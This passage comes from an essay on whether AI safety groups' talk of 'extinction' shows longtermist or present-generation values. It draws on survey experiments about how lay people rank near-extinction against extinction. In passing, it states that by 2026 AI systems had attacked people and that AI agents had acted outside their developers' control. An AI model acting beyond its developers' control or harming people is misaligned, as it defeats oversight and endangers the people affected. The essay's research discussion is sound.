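The fourth column is the same in every row. The 2023 sentence doesn't mention future generations, yet a longtermist campaign could have produced it, so we can infer little from their omission in 2026. The second column does change, but the texts have different authors, audiences and purposes. A text has to use the word "extinction" to show that experts worry about it, but not to request monitoring tools.

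### Parfit's question, put to the public

Experiments on how ordinary people think about extinction help to explain these choices. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used studies of 2,507 lay people to test Parfit's prediction that most people would see a greater difference between peace and near-extinction than between near-extinction and extinction.

In a first survey of 183 Americans, 78% considered human extinction bad. On average, respondents also thought preventing it should get somewhat more government money than areas such as education and health care.

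For the main experiment, Schubert and colleagues changed Parfit's wording. They replaced "peace", which has pleasant associations, with "no catastrophe", left the kind of catastrophe unspecified, and lowered the toll of the middle outcome from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order then said which difference was greater, the one between the first two outcomes or the one between the last two. Schubert and colleagues counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the difference between the last two.

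Each participant saw one of five versions:

- In the control version, they read only the three outcomes.
- In the animal version, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people.
- In the sterilisation version, nobody died, but 80% or 100% of people became unable to have children.
- In the reminder version, a short paragraph asked them to consider the long-term consequences. It pointed out that humanity could recover and have a long future if some people survived, but would have no future if everyone died.
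- In the utopia version, humanity went on to live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression, unless everyone died. After the 80% catastrophe it first recovered to its original size.

The researchers ran all five versions with 1,251 British participants and 855 Americans. They gave only the control and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people recruited through effective altruism channels who named existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

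| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people, at least when they were unprompted. Responses to the other versions differed from the control by a statistically significant amount in all but two cases. The sterilisation version narrowly missed significance among Americans. The utopia version missed it in the existential-risk group, most of whom had already chosen extinction in the control version.

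Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims. Those victims are less vivid in scenarios about zebras or sterilisation, and more people then notice what is special about extinction. People also tend to neglect the long term until someone mentions it. In both countries, a reminder more than doubled the share of participants who judged extinction uniquely bad, though it contained nothing they couldn't have worked out for themselves.

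The control version doesn't isolate a moral view, however, because it leaves open whether humanity recovers. Even a committed longtermist would choose the first step if they thought recovery less likely than not. Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, acknowledged that some participants may have doubted recovery or expected a poor future. The utopia version removes both doubts, and 23% of the British participants who ranked the outcomes as expected still chose the first step. That is a better estimate than the control version's 77% of how many hold something like a present-generation view, though some of that 23% may have answered carelessly.

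The problem with the utopia version is that it changes several things at once. It guarantees recovery, makes the future long and wonderful, and adds that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Schubert told his audience that the researchers had "hammered home" the contrast, and that a weaker description might have persuaded fewer people. In a later post, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, he described lay judgements on the question as relatively unstable, partly because most people have hardly thought about it.

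The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which both had a stake in the answer, helped to fund the study, according to Schubert and colleagues' funding statement. The researchers preregistered the British and American experiments and published their data, which reduces the worry that they chose results to suit their funders.

### Where extinction ranks among ordinary problems

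People can think extinction would be bad without wanting their government to make preventing it the top priority. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies run in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. About two thirds of participants said that extinction in the next hundred years would be bad, somewhat fewer than in the 2019 survey. Given a list of reasons, the Americans most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. So reasons about the future do appeal to the public when they are offered.

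How highly people prioritised extinction risk depended on how the researchers asked. When 185 Americans considered extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. But when another 251 ranked it against seven everyday issues, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Participants also disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about where to rank any other issue.

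Participants ranked extinction low even though they thought it was possible. The median American in the first study put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The median American said the chance would have to be 30% for extinction to become the top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

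Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds. In one experiment with 1,000 Americans, some participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered the median probability at which they would make preventing human extinction the top priority from 20% to 9.5%. But it had no detectable effect on how they divided limited resources between preventing extinction and other problems. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by its size. Their priorities didn't change either, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 12% to 5%.

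Even the direction of people's preferences seems unstable. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the everyday issue) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the untreated group averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, two months later. Slight differences in how the questions were asked may be enough to explain the gap.

Coleman and colleagues never asked people to rank extinction against a catastrophe with survivors, and they recommend that others do so. The fieldwork also ended in March 2024, before AI systems had attacked anyone outside a test. These studies show how people compare the badness of 80% and 100% of humanity dying, and how they rank extinction against health care, but not whether they would rather spend money on preventing extinction or preventing a recoverable pandemic.

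### Why the word "extinction" reveals so little

A longtermist who writes for the public can explain why the future matters or just say that everyone might die. The 2019 experiment suggests that the explanation would lead more readers to see extinction as uniquely bad. But a campaigner may only need readers to want less risk, and most of them already think extinction is bad. Coleman and colleagues' results also give some reason to doubt that a better argument would persuade anyone to give extinction higher priority. A longtermist therefore loses little by leaving out future generations, and avoids a dispute that could drive away signatories.

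Someone who counts only people alive today can use the word "extinction" just as sincerely, because human extinction includes the death of everyone now living. When a writer warns of extinction without mentioning future generations, we therefore learn almost nothing about how that writer ranks a catastrophe that kills 80% of people.

As an invented example, suppose an observer has a 20% credence that an organisation has adopted present-generation reasons, and expects a longtermist organisation to omit future generations from 80% of its short public texts and a present-generation organisation to omit them from all of them. One more text that omits future generations should raise the credence from 20% to about 24%. Suppose instead that the organisation publishes a statement that a recoverable catastrophe is nearly as urgent as extinction. If a longtermist organisation had a 5% chance of publishing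 such a statement and a present-generation one had a 50% chance, the credence should rise from 20% to about 71%. None of the AI safety texts in the table contains such a statement. Rosenfeld comes closest, but he gives a minimum size for the disasters his team works on and doesn't rank the ones above it.

Replacing "extinction" with "loss of control" is also hard to interpret. The change could even reflect a stricter longtermism, because for a longtermist a permanent takeover that kills nobody is almost as bad as one that kills everyone. It could equally reflect the events of 2026, which had given people a real example of AI agents acting outside their developers' control.

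Asking people directly would be a better test. In 2019, 86% of those who put existential risk first found extinction uniquely bad without prompting, compared with 23% of the British public. The first figure comes from only 28 people, so the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 68% to 94%, and those respondents didn't necessarily work at AI safety organisations. Still, it is a baseline from before most of the texts above. If a survey today put the same three outcomes to several hundred staff at those organisations and only 40% found extinction uniquely bad, that would be much stronger evidence of a change of view than the wording of any open letter.
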